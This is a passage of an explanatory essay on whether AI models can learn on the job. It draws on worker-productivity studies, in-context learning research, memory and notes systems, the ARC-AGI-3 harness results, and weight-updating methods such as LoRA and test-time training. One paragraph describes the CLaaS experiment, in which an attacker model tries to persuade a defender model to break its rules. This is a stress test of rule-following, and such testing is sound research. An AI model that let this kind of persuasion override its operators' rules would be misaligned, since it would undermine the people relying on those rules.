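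The economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers had taken over some kinds of work but not others. A conventional program follows explicit rules, so a programmer can automate a task only if somebody can state the rules for it. That makes it possible to automate bookkeeping but not writing a tactful refusal, because nobody can say exactly what makes a refusal tactful.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that machine learning weakens this obstacle because it infers how to do a task from examples. A language model can write a tactful refusal after training on many of them. The researchers tested the idea at a large American software company whose agents answered technical questions from small businesses by online chat. An outside firm had trained an AI assistant on the company's past conversations, labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it had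 taken, and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could ignore.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare how agents' performance changed after they received it with how it changed among agents who were still waiting. Across the 5,179 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained little and may have given slightly worse service. Agents who had used the assistant for two months did as well as unaided agents with more than six months in the job.

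*The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) charts how customer-support agents' output varied with experience. New agents solved about 1.75 problems per hour. Those without an AI assistant reached about 2.6 after ten months, a rise of nearly half, although some of that may reflect weaker agents leaving. Those who had the assistant from the start reached about 3.4 after five months.

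So the learning was worth a lot, and the company's records contained much of it. Good agents had habits they may never have explained to anyone, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis, and a model could learn these from transcripts and pass them on to beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on relatively rare problems, which an individual agent seldom sees but which recur in a large collection of conversations. This is a small example of pooled learning, in which the model draws on what many people have learned.

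The AI assistant also continued to depend on people for training data. When it had too little data for a situation, it made no suggestion, and the customer support agent had to manage alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that such systems will become less effective at new problems if top workers stop contributing good conversations. Somebody has to handle a new fault before there is any record of how to fix it.

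The experiment suggests that knowledge being tacit doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning it. A scarcity of examples is a greater obstacle. A producer's taste in opening clips may be no harder to put into words than tact is, but a model is trained on countless tactful messages and perhaps none of her edits. Patel's saxophone students had only written descriptions to learn from, whereas an office can often save the examples themselves. The customer-support company had millions of examples, so its case doesn't show whether a frozen model can learn enough from a handful.

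### How long professionals take

For professional work, the best evidence comes from *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a survey of managers at 2,747 Danish firms. The managers estimated how many years someone aged 35 or over, hired into the firm's most common occupation with no relevant experience, would need before further time at the firm made no meaningful difference to the person's productivity.

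About half of the firms answered one year, 38% said at least three, and 10% said five or more. Jobs that Danish statisticians classify as requiring a high level of knowledge took 2.9 years on average, compared with 1.8 for office and customer-service jobs and 1.5 for unskilled manual work. These times are much longer than the few months at Safelite, as Shaw and Lazear had expected for more complex jobs.

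Caplin and colleagues then asked how the answer would change if the new employee had already done similar work elsewhere, which comes close to separating Becker's two kinds of human capital. Experience shortened the time needed at the firm but didn't eliminate it. Across all jobs, a newcomer with no relevant experience needed 2.2 years, and one with more than ten years' experience still needed 0.7 years.

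To turn years into output, they combined these answers with information on wages and assumed that productivity grows by a steady percentage until it reaches its maximum. Their estimates imply the following gaps on arrival:

| Time to full productivity without experience | Output gap with no relevant experience | Output gap with ten or more years' experience |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 11% | 6% |
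| 2 years | 20% | 7% |
| 3–4 years | 28% | 8% |
| 5 years or more | 36% | 8% |

A model that already knows the trade is more like the newcomers in the last column. On these figures, an employer who replaced one experienced worker with another every day would lose only 6 to 8% of output, far less than Patel's argument seems to need.

That estimate is probably too low. The managers answered in years, so a smooth curve fitted to their answers can't show a bad first week, when even a veteran doesn't know where the files are or whom to ask. At Safelite, most of the improvement came in the first three months. Caplin and colleagues also chose the most cautious setting for one part of their model, and other settings would make the gaps larger. The 0.7-year figure is more reliable, and it means that people with a decade in an occupation still need more than half a year to learn about a new employer.

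For the jobs that take longest to learn, the estimates also imply that an employer who took on a complete beginner each year would lose about 34% of output, against 36% with a new beginner every day, because one year is too short to learn much of a job that takes nearly six. In these jobs, unlike at Safelite, a system that remembered everything for a few months and then started afresh would gain little.

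### What wages conceal

Economists have more often tried to measure firm-specific skill through pay. If knowledge of the firm is valuable, wages should rise more with *tenure*, the time a worker has spent with one employer, than with experience in the occupation. Caplin and colleagues report that earlier estimates of the return to tenure range from less than 1% to 4% a year. In the studies they compare, the return to experience is usually higher, at about 2% a year in one study and 6 to 10% early in a career in another.

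Those numbers are weak evidence that most of what raises a worker's value is portable, and therefore something a developer could train in advance. They measure wages, which are a poor guide to output. At Safelite, a given hourly worker's pay didn't rise at all in the first 19 months, while output rose steeply.

The Danish survey shows the same thing across many occupations. Caplin and colleagues compared two imaginary workers with equal experience, one who had gained it all at the firm and one who had just arrived. In jobs that take at least five years to learn, gaining the experience at the firm added 1.1% a year to wages but 3.0% a year to productivity. Experience in the occupation added another 4.6% a year to productivity, so knowledge of the firm accounted for about two fifths of productivity growth. In jobs that take one year to learn, it accounted for nine tenths.

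The employer-specific share of on-the-job learning is largest in jobs with the least to learn. Workers in simple jobs soon know the work itself, and what remains is mostly how their particular employer does it. Knowledge-intensive jobs require more general and more employer-specific learning. Training a model in everything general about such an occupation would cover more than half of a beginner's improvement, but the model would still have a good deal to learn in the workplace.

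### How much of this applies to office work?

Work on windshields and cars is very different from the work in Patel's studio. Customer support is office work, but it is unusual because thousands of people handle similar problems and a computer records every word. The Danish survey includes managers and professionals, but it measures employers' opinions of how long learning takes. Caplin and colleagues found that the firms' answers about wages and occupations matched official registers well, but no register could confirm their estimates of how many years learning takes.

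The survey also covered each firm's most common job, so it largely missed specialists, who may well have more to learn that no colleague can teach them. None of these studies followed a video editor, a trial lawyer or a campaign manager from their first day. That would be hard to do because there is no agreed way to measure their weekly output.

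## What can a frozen model learn from its context and notes?

The Danish managers estimated that someone with more than ten years in an occupation still takes about 0.7 years to become fully productive at a new employer. A frozen model in the same position would have to get those months of experience from its context window and notes. Its ability to do so depends on how a network with fixed weights uses material it never saw in training, and on how much of that material is practical to keep.

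### How earlier text changes later output

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks that rely on an operation called *attention*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In each layer it multiplies that vector by three fixed grids of weights to get three more vectors, called the *key*, *value* and *query*. Roughly, a token's key indicates what kind of information the token carries, its value contains that information, and its query indicates what kind of information would help at that point in the text.

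When the model processes a new token, it multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match. A function called softmax converts the totals into shares that add up to one, so two earlier tokens with totals of 2 and 0 get shares of 88% and 12%. The model then averages the earlier tokens' values in those proportions and adds the result to the new token's vector. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues write the whole step as:

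new vector = old vector + Σ P V softmax(Kᵀq)

Here q is the query, K and V hold the keys and values, and P is another fixed grid of weights. The sum is over several *heads*, which are copies of the operation that run in parallel with different weights.

On Monday, the AI editor stored keys and values for the producer's correction in every layer. When the model chose an opening for the second clip, its queries matched some of those keys, and the matching values changed the numbers it used to compute its choice. On Tuesday, the context window was empty, so the correction no longer affected the model's choices.

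### Learning within a single pass

Attention can do more than look things up. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a frozen transformer can use it to reproduce a step of *gradient descent* on examples in its context. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

They used a simple problem, finding the W in a rule y = Wx from N example pairs. If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives:

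W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then:

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

The second line is attention without the softmax, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as the keys, and the example outputs as the values. Suppose the context contains the pairs 1→2 and 2→4, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves W from 0 to 2, which gives a prediction of 6 for an input of 3. Attention computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6, without changing any weight.

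To test whether trained transformers actually work this way, von Oswald and colleagues trained small ones on a stream of new regression problems. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside its training range. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. Five-layer networks did better than five steps of ordinary gradient descent, and behaved like an improved version of it that also transforms the inputs at each step.

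Von Oswald and colleagues say that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression. Researchers disagree about the exact method even in that setting. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of how the slope of the error changes and so needs fewer steps. Neither result comes close to showing that a model can learn an editor's taste from context. But both make it hard to argue that a frozen model only retrieves what it already knew, since these networks worked out rules they had never seen.

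The results also suggest a limit on how much a model can learn in a single pass through the network. If each layer does about one step of learning, a model with 80 layers can do about 80 steps, whereas pretraining involves hundreds of thousands.

### What six months of context would cost

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store takes up far more space than the text:

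bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads per layer. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number usually takes 2 bytes. That makes 327,680 bytes per token, about 80,000 times as much as the roughly four characters the token stands for.

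Suppose a worker takes in 200 tokens a minute, about the pace of ordinary speech, for eight hours a day. That is 96,000 tokens a day, which need 31 gigabytes of memory. Over six months, or about 125 working days, the total reaches 12 million tokens and 3.9 terabytes. This is 28 times the size of the model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, and it would fill about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The model would also have to compare every new token with all 12 million earlier ones.

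This takes a lot of memory, but it is possible, and engineers can reduce the amount. Llama's 64 query heads already share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the memory needed to an eighth. Using one byte per number would halve what remains. The length of the context window is a bigger problem. Llama 3.1's window holds 128,000 tokens, little more than one working day's worth, and even a window of two million tokens holds only about four working weeks.

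The estimate also counts only words. At Patel's figure of a million tokens per hour of video, 96,000 tokens cover less than six minutes. An editor who watched six hours of video a day would take in 750 million tokens in six months, and the store would grow to about 250 terabytes.

### Summaries, searches and rules

In practice, software keeps much less than this. It can summarise old material, which developers call *compaction*, but whoever or whatever writes the summary has to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter later. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the model was meant to follow. A dropped rule is especially awkward because the model can't tell from the summary that it is missing.

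*Retrieval* avoids that loss by keeping the full text outside the window and fetching passages that match a search. But if the producer has written that she hates a piece of music, an AI editor will find the remark only if it searches for comments on the piece before using it.

Even with the right documents, models may fail to apply them correctly. In one set of tests, models acted as bank staff and had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents. According to Tablan and colleagues, leading models succeeded on about 25% of single attempts. When researchers put the crucial documents directly in the prompt, the best models still succeeded only about 40% of the time.

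A third approach is to turn experience into short written rules. Tablan and colleagues tried this on the same banking tasks with two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model attempted 97 tasks four times, with another model playing the customer. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and could search its rules in later attempts. In one version, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

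| Model | No memory | Told only success or failure | Also given corrections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not run | 39.7% |

These are average success rates over all four attempts. With corrections, Sonnet went from 26 successes on the first attempt to 48 on the fourth. Sonnet's rules also helped another model, Mistral, whose success rate rose to 28.9% with them, well above what it achieved with its own rules. A firm that switched models could therefore keep what the old one had learned, which it can't do when an experienced employee leaves.

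Tablan and colleagues sell the memory system used in this experiment, though they have released their data and code. They also tested it under favourable conditions, since the same tasks kept coming back and the feedback was never wrong. A bank's customers would not repeat requests or give correct feedback so reliably.

By the end of the first round, the store contained rules from most of the other tasks, but the agents with memory did no better than those without it on tasks they were meeting for the first time. The agents with memory learned how to handle particular situations but showed little sign of getting better at banking in general. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the tasks are largely independent of one another. That may be so, but a human trainee who had worked through 90 bank cases would probably handle the 91st better.

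The models could also fail tasks they had already passed. After Mistral passed a task in the version with corrections, it failed the same task on the next attempt about a third of the time.

### Byrnes's objection: information and knowledge

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks longer context windows and better notes address only part of the problem. They help a model keep track of information, but he uses "continual learning" to mean acquiring knowledge, by which he means new ways of understanding the world that a learner can keep building on. His examples are a program that becomes an expert at a board game by playing itself a million times and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she might become at 35.

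To explain why a frozen model can't do this kind of learning, he imagines a program learning the Atari game Breakout. It starts by playing at random and improves over a million steps by changing its weights. A transformer trains on a record of those steps until it can predict the program's moves, and then its developer freezes it. Over the next ten million moves, the original program might keep improving and find strategies that weren't in that record. Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer wouldn't, even if every move fitted in its context window.

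Byrnes's reason is that the frozen transformer would have to imitate, in its temporary calculations, millions of changes to another network's weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the other network's learning procedure and run it, but a real transformer can only do the computation that fits in its layers. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the results of millions of learning steps is to carry them out by changing the weights. He accepts, citing von Oswald and colleagues, that context might reproduce about a minute of human learning.

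He makes a similar argument about language. Suppose a developer removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student who finishes the chapter on matrices brings that understanding to the next chapter, but the model's weights stay the same, so it must work through the whole chain of ideas again for every token it produces. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard problems that go beyond the books, though nobody has run the experiment.

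Finally, Byrnes discusses the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has entertained the idea that longer contexts might be enough. Byrnes thinks human geniuses left undisturbed for 100 years would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think frozen models would, however much they wrote down.

### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers replied that a model isn't limited to a single pass, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. A long chain of written reasoning can therefore involve far more steps than the network has layers. A model could write an explanation of matrices, read it back, and use it to help it understand eigenvectors. The stored keys and values would then serve much the same purpose as updated weights. One of these readers agreed that current models were bad at this, but thought reinforcement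 learning could teach them to write explanations they could easily use later.

Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that anything the model writes would only be another textbook, which it would have to read with the same unchanged weights. The disagreement is therefore about whether any text could let a frozen model grasp a deep new idea quickly, and whether the model could write that text. Von Oswald's experiments can't settle this because they involve rules simple enough to learn in a few steps.

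Another reader cited research in which a transformer trained on records of a teacher agent's learning appeared to overtake the teacher. Byrnes pointed out that the records probably included the teacher's later and better play, so the transformer might have learned a good strategy without learning how to learn. The reader conceded that he had misread a graph. As a cleaner test, Byrnes suggested ending the records while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the transformer goes on to outperform everything in them. He found no such result in the papers he checked. One reader reported a toy example in which a small network learned to imitate a strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps and continued to learn up to the 100th. That strategy needs little more than a running average for each machine, so it is much easier to imitate than the process of learning Breakout.

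Another objection is that Byrnes's argument might have seemed just as strong against abilities that models now have. Ten years ago, a sceptic could have argued that no frozen network would navigate an unfamiliar codebase for eight hours, since that requires learning. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code wouldn't need to learn anything new for such a task, only to combine familiar things. He also counted it as evidence for his view that models had not given mathematicians useful new concepts. That evidence has become weaker, at least as a guide to what frozen models can achieve, because by July 2026 a frozen OpenAI model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. But a solution to an open problem need not contain a new concept, so this result is compatible with Byrnes's observation.

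For ordinary jobs, Byrnes's reply about code may matter more than his main argument. If models already know so much that a day of programming involves no new concepts, the same could be true of much office work. A rule about how to open a clip, or which supplier always pays late, is new information in familiar terms. Experienced hires probably spend most of the managers' 0.7 years learning such things. Byrnes's main argument therefore supports claim A, about general AI, more strongly than claim B, about the economy. It would matter for B if the largest economic effects depended on AI founding new fields without people.

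### Lambert's "systems problem"

Nathan Lambert reached a nearly opposite conclusion from the same limitation. He argued in Interconnects in 2025 that continual learning in Patel's sense was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought developers should stop trying to make models learn as people do, since aircraft makers hadn't improved on the Wright brothers' plane by imitating birds more closely. He expected language models to learn continually in their own way, as they already reasoned in their own way.

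Lambert blamed Patel's poor results on missing context. He said most people used models for one reply at a time, but to do complex intellectual work a model would need to search and reason over everything a person had recently written, sent and received. He was confident a model could give him useful advice if someone built a tool that held all his posts, with their topics and readership figures. He expected more context and more computing power to make such systems "indistinguishable from continual learning". He agreed with Patel that language models without the new memory features were hopeless at continual learning.

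Lambert expected better management of his own context to be available in 2026, but thought companies would need until 2027 to learn to use it well enough that it felt like rapid adaptation.

Products now largely match the first forecast. Anthropic's agents keep files between sessions and tidy them on a schedule, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, a programming agent, summarise long conversations as they go. The best evidence on whether better context management also produces better learning comes from a set of puzzle games.

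### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning, and combine these lessons over at least six levels. To score 100%, a model must use no more actions than the human standard, so a model that tries actions at random scores badly.

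People could solve every game, but in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. The games isolate the ability to learn something new on the spot, so critics of frozen models could reasonably have taken these scores as confirmation of their view.

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Its report, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes two faults in the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also began deleting the oldest moves. Because of these faults, the model had to work out the game again at every turn.

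OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. With the same weights, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. This strongly supports Lambert, since changing the system made the model learn better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies.

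Newer models did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their reasoning and summarises long conversations. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, which it reached on the adapted harness. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

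The gap between the two setups gives a rough idea of how much notes leave out. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights and played the same games in both, but its notes on the standard harness preserved less than its stored reasoning and summaries on the adapted one. Longer thinking made up for some of the loss. On the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at a low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the highest. On the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

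GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

GPT-6 Astra's notes are a small example of a model writing down a new representation and building on it, as Byrnes's critics described. For each game, it invented a compact algebra to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, and it relied on this notation later. But the games draw only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics, so this is very different from learning linear algebra from nothing.

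Developers may also have trained their models on many similar puzzles. ARC Prize thinks this happened with its two earlier tests. In one of them, Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour, although nobody had given it the code. Keeping games private makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and a person can finish any of them in about 20 minutes. The foundation itself says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

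### Longer documents and more sessions

Jobs also require people to learn from manuals, contracts and records. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 500 collections of material they were unlikely to have seen in training. Experts wrote much of it from scratch. For example, they wrote a full legal system for an invented country, including precedents, and the model had to decide cases under it. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

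Models most often failed by ignoring something in the material. They did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. Length wasn't the main obstacle, since the average input was about 10,000 tokens and the longest 65,000, which fits easily in a modern context window. Two later papers, *Context-CoT* (2026) and *CLBench-V* (2026), likewise distinguish the ability to take in a long text from the ability to learn from it. On this evidence, Lambert's approach of providing more context would not be enough, because a model can have all the relevant context and still fail to use it.

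But these scores are from February, and the models tested are even older. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, so today's models might solve more than a quarter of these tasks.

Fewer tests follow an agent from one session to the next. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who works on such tests, complains that people in the field talk about how smart agents are and hardly at all about how much they learn. The banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues is one of the few that measure improvement directly, and it covers four attempts at each task. They also cite AgingBench, which measures how agents deteriorate over time. As a store of notes grows, similar entries can interfere with one another, and an agent that records a change in one place may keep using the old version elsewhere. Prices, staff and preferences change constantly in an office,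 so these faults could make an agent's notes less reliable the longer it works there.

None of these tests covers months in one job. A test more like the Safelite records would keep a frozen model in one job for six months and compare its output each month with that of a new hire and of a fresh copy without notes. The model would have to choose what to write in its notes and deal with late and mistaken feedback. By the end, it would have processed about 12 million tokens, more than 180 times the longest input in CL-bench.

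## Can deployed models learn by changing their weights?

A model with frozen weights that did one job for six months would have to look up what it had learned in its notes every time it needed it. The alternative is to keep training the model while it works, so that its weights store the lessons. This is hard because the training must preserve the model's existing skills, use only the feedback from one workplace, and come at a price the employer will pay.

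### How a network forgets

Imagine a network with only two weights that scores clips for the AI editor:

score = w₁ × boldness + w₂ × humour

It trains first on interviews. A typical interview clip has a boldness of 1 and a humour of 0, and the producer thinks it deserves a score of 1. Both weights start at 0. Training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, because w₂ has no effect on the score of a clip without humour.

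Next the network trains on comedy. A typical comedy clip has a boldness of 1 and a humour of 1 and should score 3, but the network scores it 1. Both weights affect this score equally, so gradient descent raises them by the same amount until the score is right. The weights are then w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The interview clip, which used to score 1, now scores 2.

Catastrophic forgetting is the same thing on a larger scale. The small network could have scored both clips correctly with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, but training missed that solution because it measured only the error on comedy. In a large model, each weight contributes to many skills, so a change that improves one can worsen others.

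Researchers first saw toy networks forget old skills as they learned new ones more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and much larger models still do. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which models with one to seven billion weights lost some of their reasoning and reading comprehension as they trained on new instructions, and the larger models lost more. Another study they cite suggests that some of the lost ability can be recovered, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task.

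People forget too, but gradually. Transformer attributes this to a division of labour in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly. Ordinary neural networks have no such division.

### Protecting old skills

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which means mixing old examples in with the new ones. If training alternates between interview clips and comedy clips, the network settles on weights of 1 and 2. Replay also works on language models. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which models with up to ten billion weights learned from large new collections of text with almost no loss, because the developers mixed in a small share of the original training data. But replay requires someone to have kept that data, and a customer who adapts another company's model usually doesn't have it.

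A second remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, *elastic weight consolidation*, in 2017. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, it minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the network's answers on task A are to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for changing weights. In the clip example, the interview score depends on w₁ but not w₂, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, and only changes to w₁ are penalized. Training therefore leaves w₁ at 1 and raises w₂ to 2, which solves both tasks without using any old examples.

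The example is an easy case for the method because it leaves one weight completely free. After a hundred tasks, few weights may be free, and a penalty strong enough to protect the old skills will also block new ones.

The most popular remedy in practice is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is the grid of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses:

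W′ = W + BA

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, B is a 4,096 by 16 grid and A is a 16 by 4,096 grid, so the developer trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Together, A and B are called an *adapter*. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, and a firm that keeps dated copies of it can undo bad training by going back to an earlier copy.

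The low rank also means the adapter can change the layer's output along only 16 directions. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are handy for altering recipes but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, reports that models trained with LoRA learn less than fully fine-tuned models but also forget less of what they already knew.

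Replay, weight penalties and LoRA all work with an ordinary transformer and require only a training loop around it. Some newer methods change more.

### Learning while reading

*Test-time training* adjusts a model's weights while it is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies this to long documents. Its model, TTT-E2E, can attend only to the most recent stretch of text. To retain information from earlier text, the model trains on the document as it reads, predicting each next token and using the error to update some of its weights. Pretraining includes this same process, so the model starts from weights that a few quick updates can improve.

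With three billion weights, TTT-E2E gained as much from longer text as a transformer with full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. The full-attention model was still much better at finding one exact detail. TTT-E2E's architecture is close to a standard transformer, but the developer has to pretrain the model to update its weights this way. The updates also served only the document being processed. TTT-E2E is therefore a faster way to handle a long session, but its tests don't show that what the model learned in that session would still help after months of other work.

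Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) produces a lasting update to a model's weights. A second network reads a document and, in a single pass, writes a LoRA adapter for the main model, which can then answer questions about the document without having it in its context window. The main model found a planted fact almost every time, even in texts more than four times as long as its window. It can be an ordinary transformer, although the second network must be trained first. Recalling a planted fact is what Byrnes would call keeping track of information, so the result doesn't resolve his doubts about acquiring knowledge.

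Google's researchers have gone further and changed the architecture. Transformer describes two of their designs. Titans attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model, and the memory network updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, arranges a model's weights in layers that change at different speeds. The fast layers take in new information immediately while the slow ones stay stable, much as the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly.

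HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests measured how well it kept memories, not whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design probably just makes "the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that it was enough. So far, the evidence for a new architecture comes from small models, and ordinary transformers have produced the stronger results on learning from experience.

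### One chance at each task

Learning from work is harder than learning from a document, because actions at work have consequences and can rarely be retried. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a training loop built for this situation. While an agent works, the system stores its attempts and their scores in a buffer. A separate chip repeatedly samples from the buffer, trains a LoRA adapter on the samples, and loads the new adapter into the running model. The customer only has to change one line of code.

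Fallah and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This model, the defender, had to follow complicated rules while another model, the attacker, tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender trained on each of 100 scenarios once, in five groups, and after each group the researchers tested it on all five. They compared three training algorithms with in-context learning from examples of earlier scenarios.

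| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups | Final success, all groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| In-context learning | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from a numerical score, while SDPO, the best of the three, can learn from feedback in words. Feedback such as "Open on the guest's boldest claim" contains much more information than a low score. In SDPO, the model processes its attempt again with the feedback in its context window, and training moves its weights towards what it would have written with that feedback from the start. This turns a temporary improvement in context into a lasting one, which is what the AI editor needed on Monday night.

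Keeping each attempt available for replay over more updates also improved performance with REINFORCE++, up to 25 updates. Beyond that, performance became unstable because the old attempts no longer resembled what the model would do. SDPO remained stable at 50 updates.

The final scores include scenarios the model had trained on, so the 61.2% on unseen groups is better evidence of learning. But in-context learning did no better than no learning at all, so it is a weak baseline. Written rules like those Tablan and colleagues used on banking tasks might have done better, but Fallah and colleagues didn't test any. An automatic checker also scored every attempt, whereas a producer may comment on only one clip in ten.

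### Prompts and weights under the same test

The fairest comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a July paper by researchers from Berkeley and elsewhere. They ran eight methods through the same sequences of tasks, mostly on Qwen3-8B:

- GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone. GEPA rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a written playbook.
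- SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains all the weights on correct answers. SDFT does the same but also pulls the model towards the answers it would have given at the previous stage.
- GRPO makes eight attempts at each question and reinforces the better ones. SDPO trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse attempts, and so differs from the version in CLaaS despite the shared name.
- Cartridges compresses a long text into a trained block of keys and values that takes up the space of 2,048 tokens. In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

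SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO need only a training loop around an ordinary transformer. Cartridges and In-place TTT also change how the model runs, but a developer can add them to an existing model.

Each sequence has K stages. After every stage the researchers tested the model on all of them, past and future. If R(i, j) is the score on stage j after learning stages 1 to i, and R(0, j) is the original model's score, then:

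backward transfer = average over stages k before the last of [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

forward transfer = average over stages k after the first of [R(k−1, k) − R(0, k)]

If a model scores 70% on finance just after studying it but 50% after the final stage, it has forgotten some of what it learned, and the drop contributes −20 points to backward transfer. Positive forward transfer means that earlier stages helped with one the model hadn't reached yet, which is closer to what an employer wants from experience.

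When the model moved between unrelated subjects, from using software tools to finance to biology, rewriting its instructions with GEPA brought quick gains that didn't last. The finance score improved by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above those of the original model. The model learned little with Cartridges or In-place TTT.

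The loss under GEPA is partly due to the experiment's rules, though. The method had to carry a single set of instructions from one stage to the next, while an office could save the finance instructions in a file and open them when a finance question came in. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been formatting errors.

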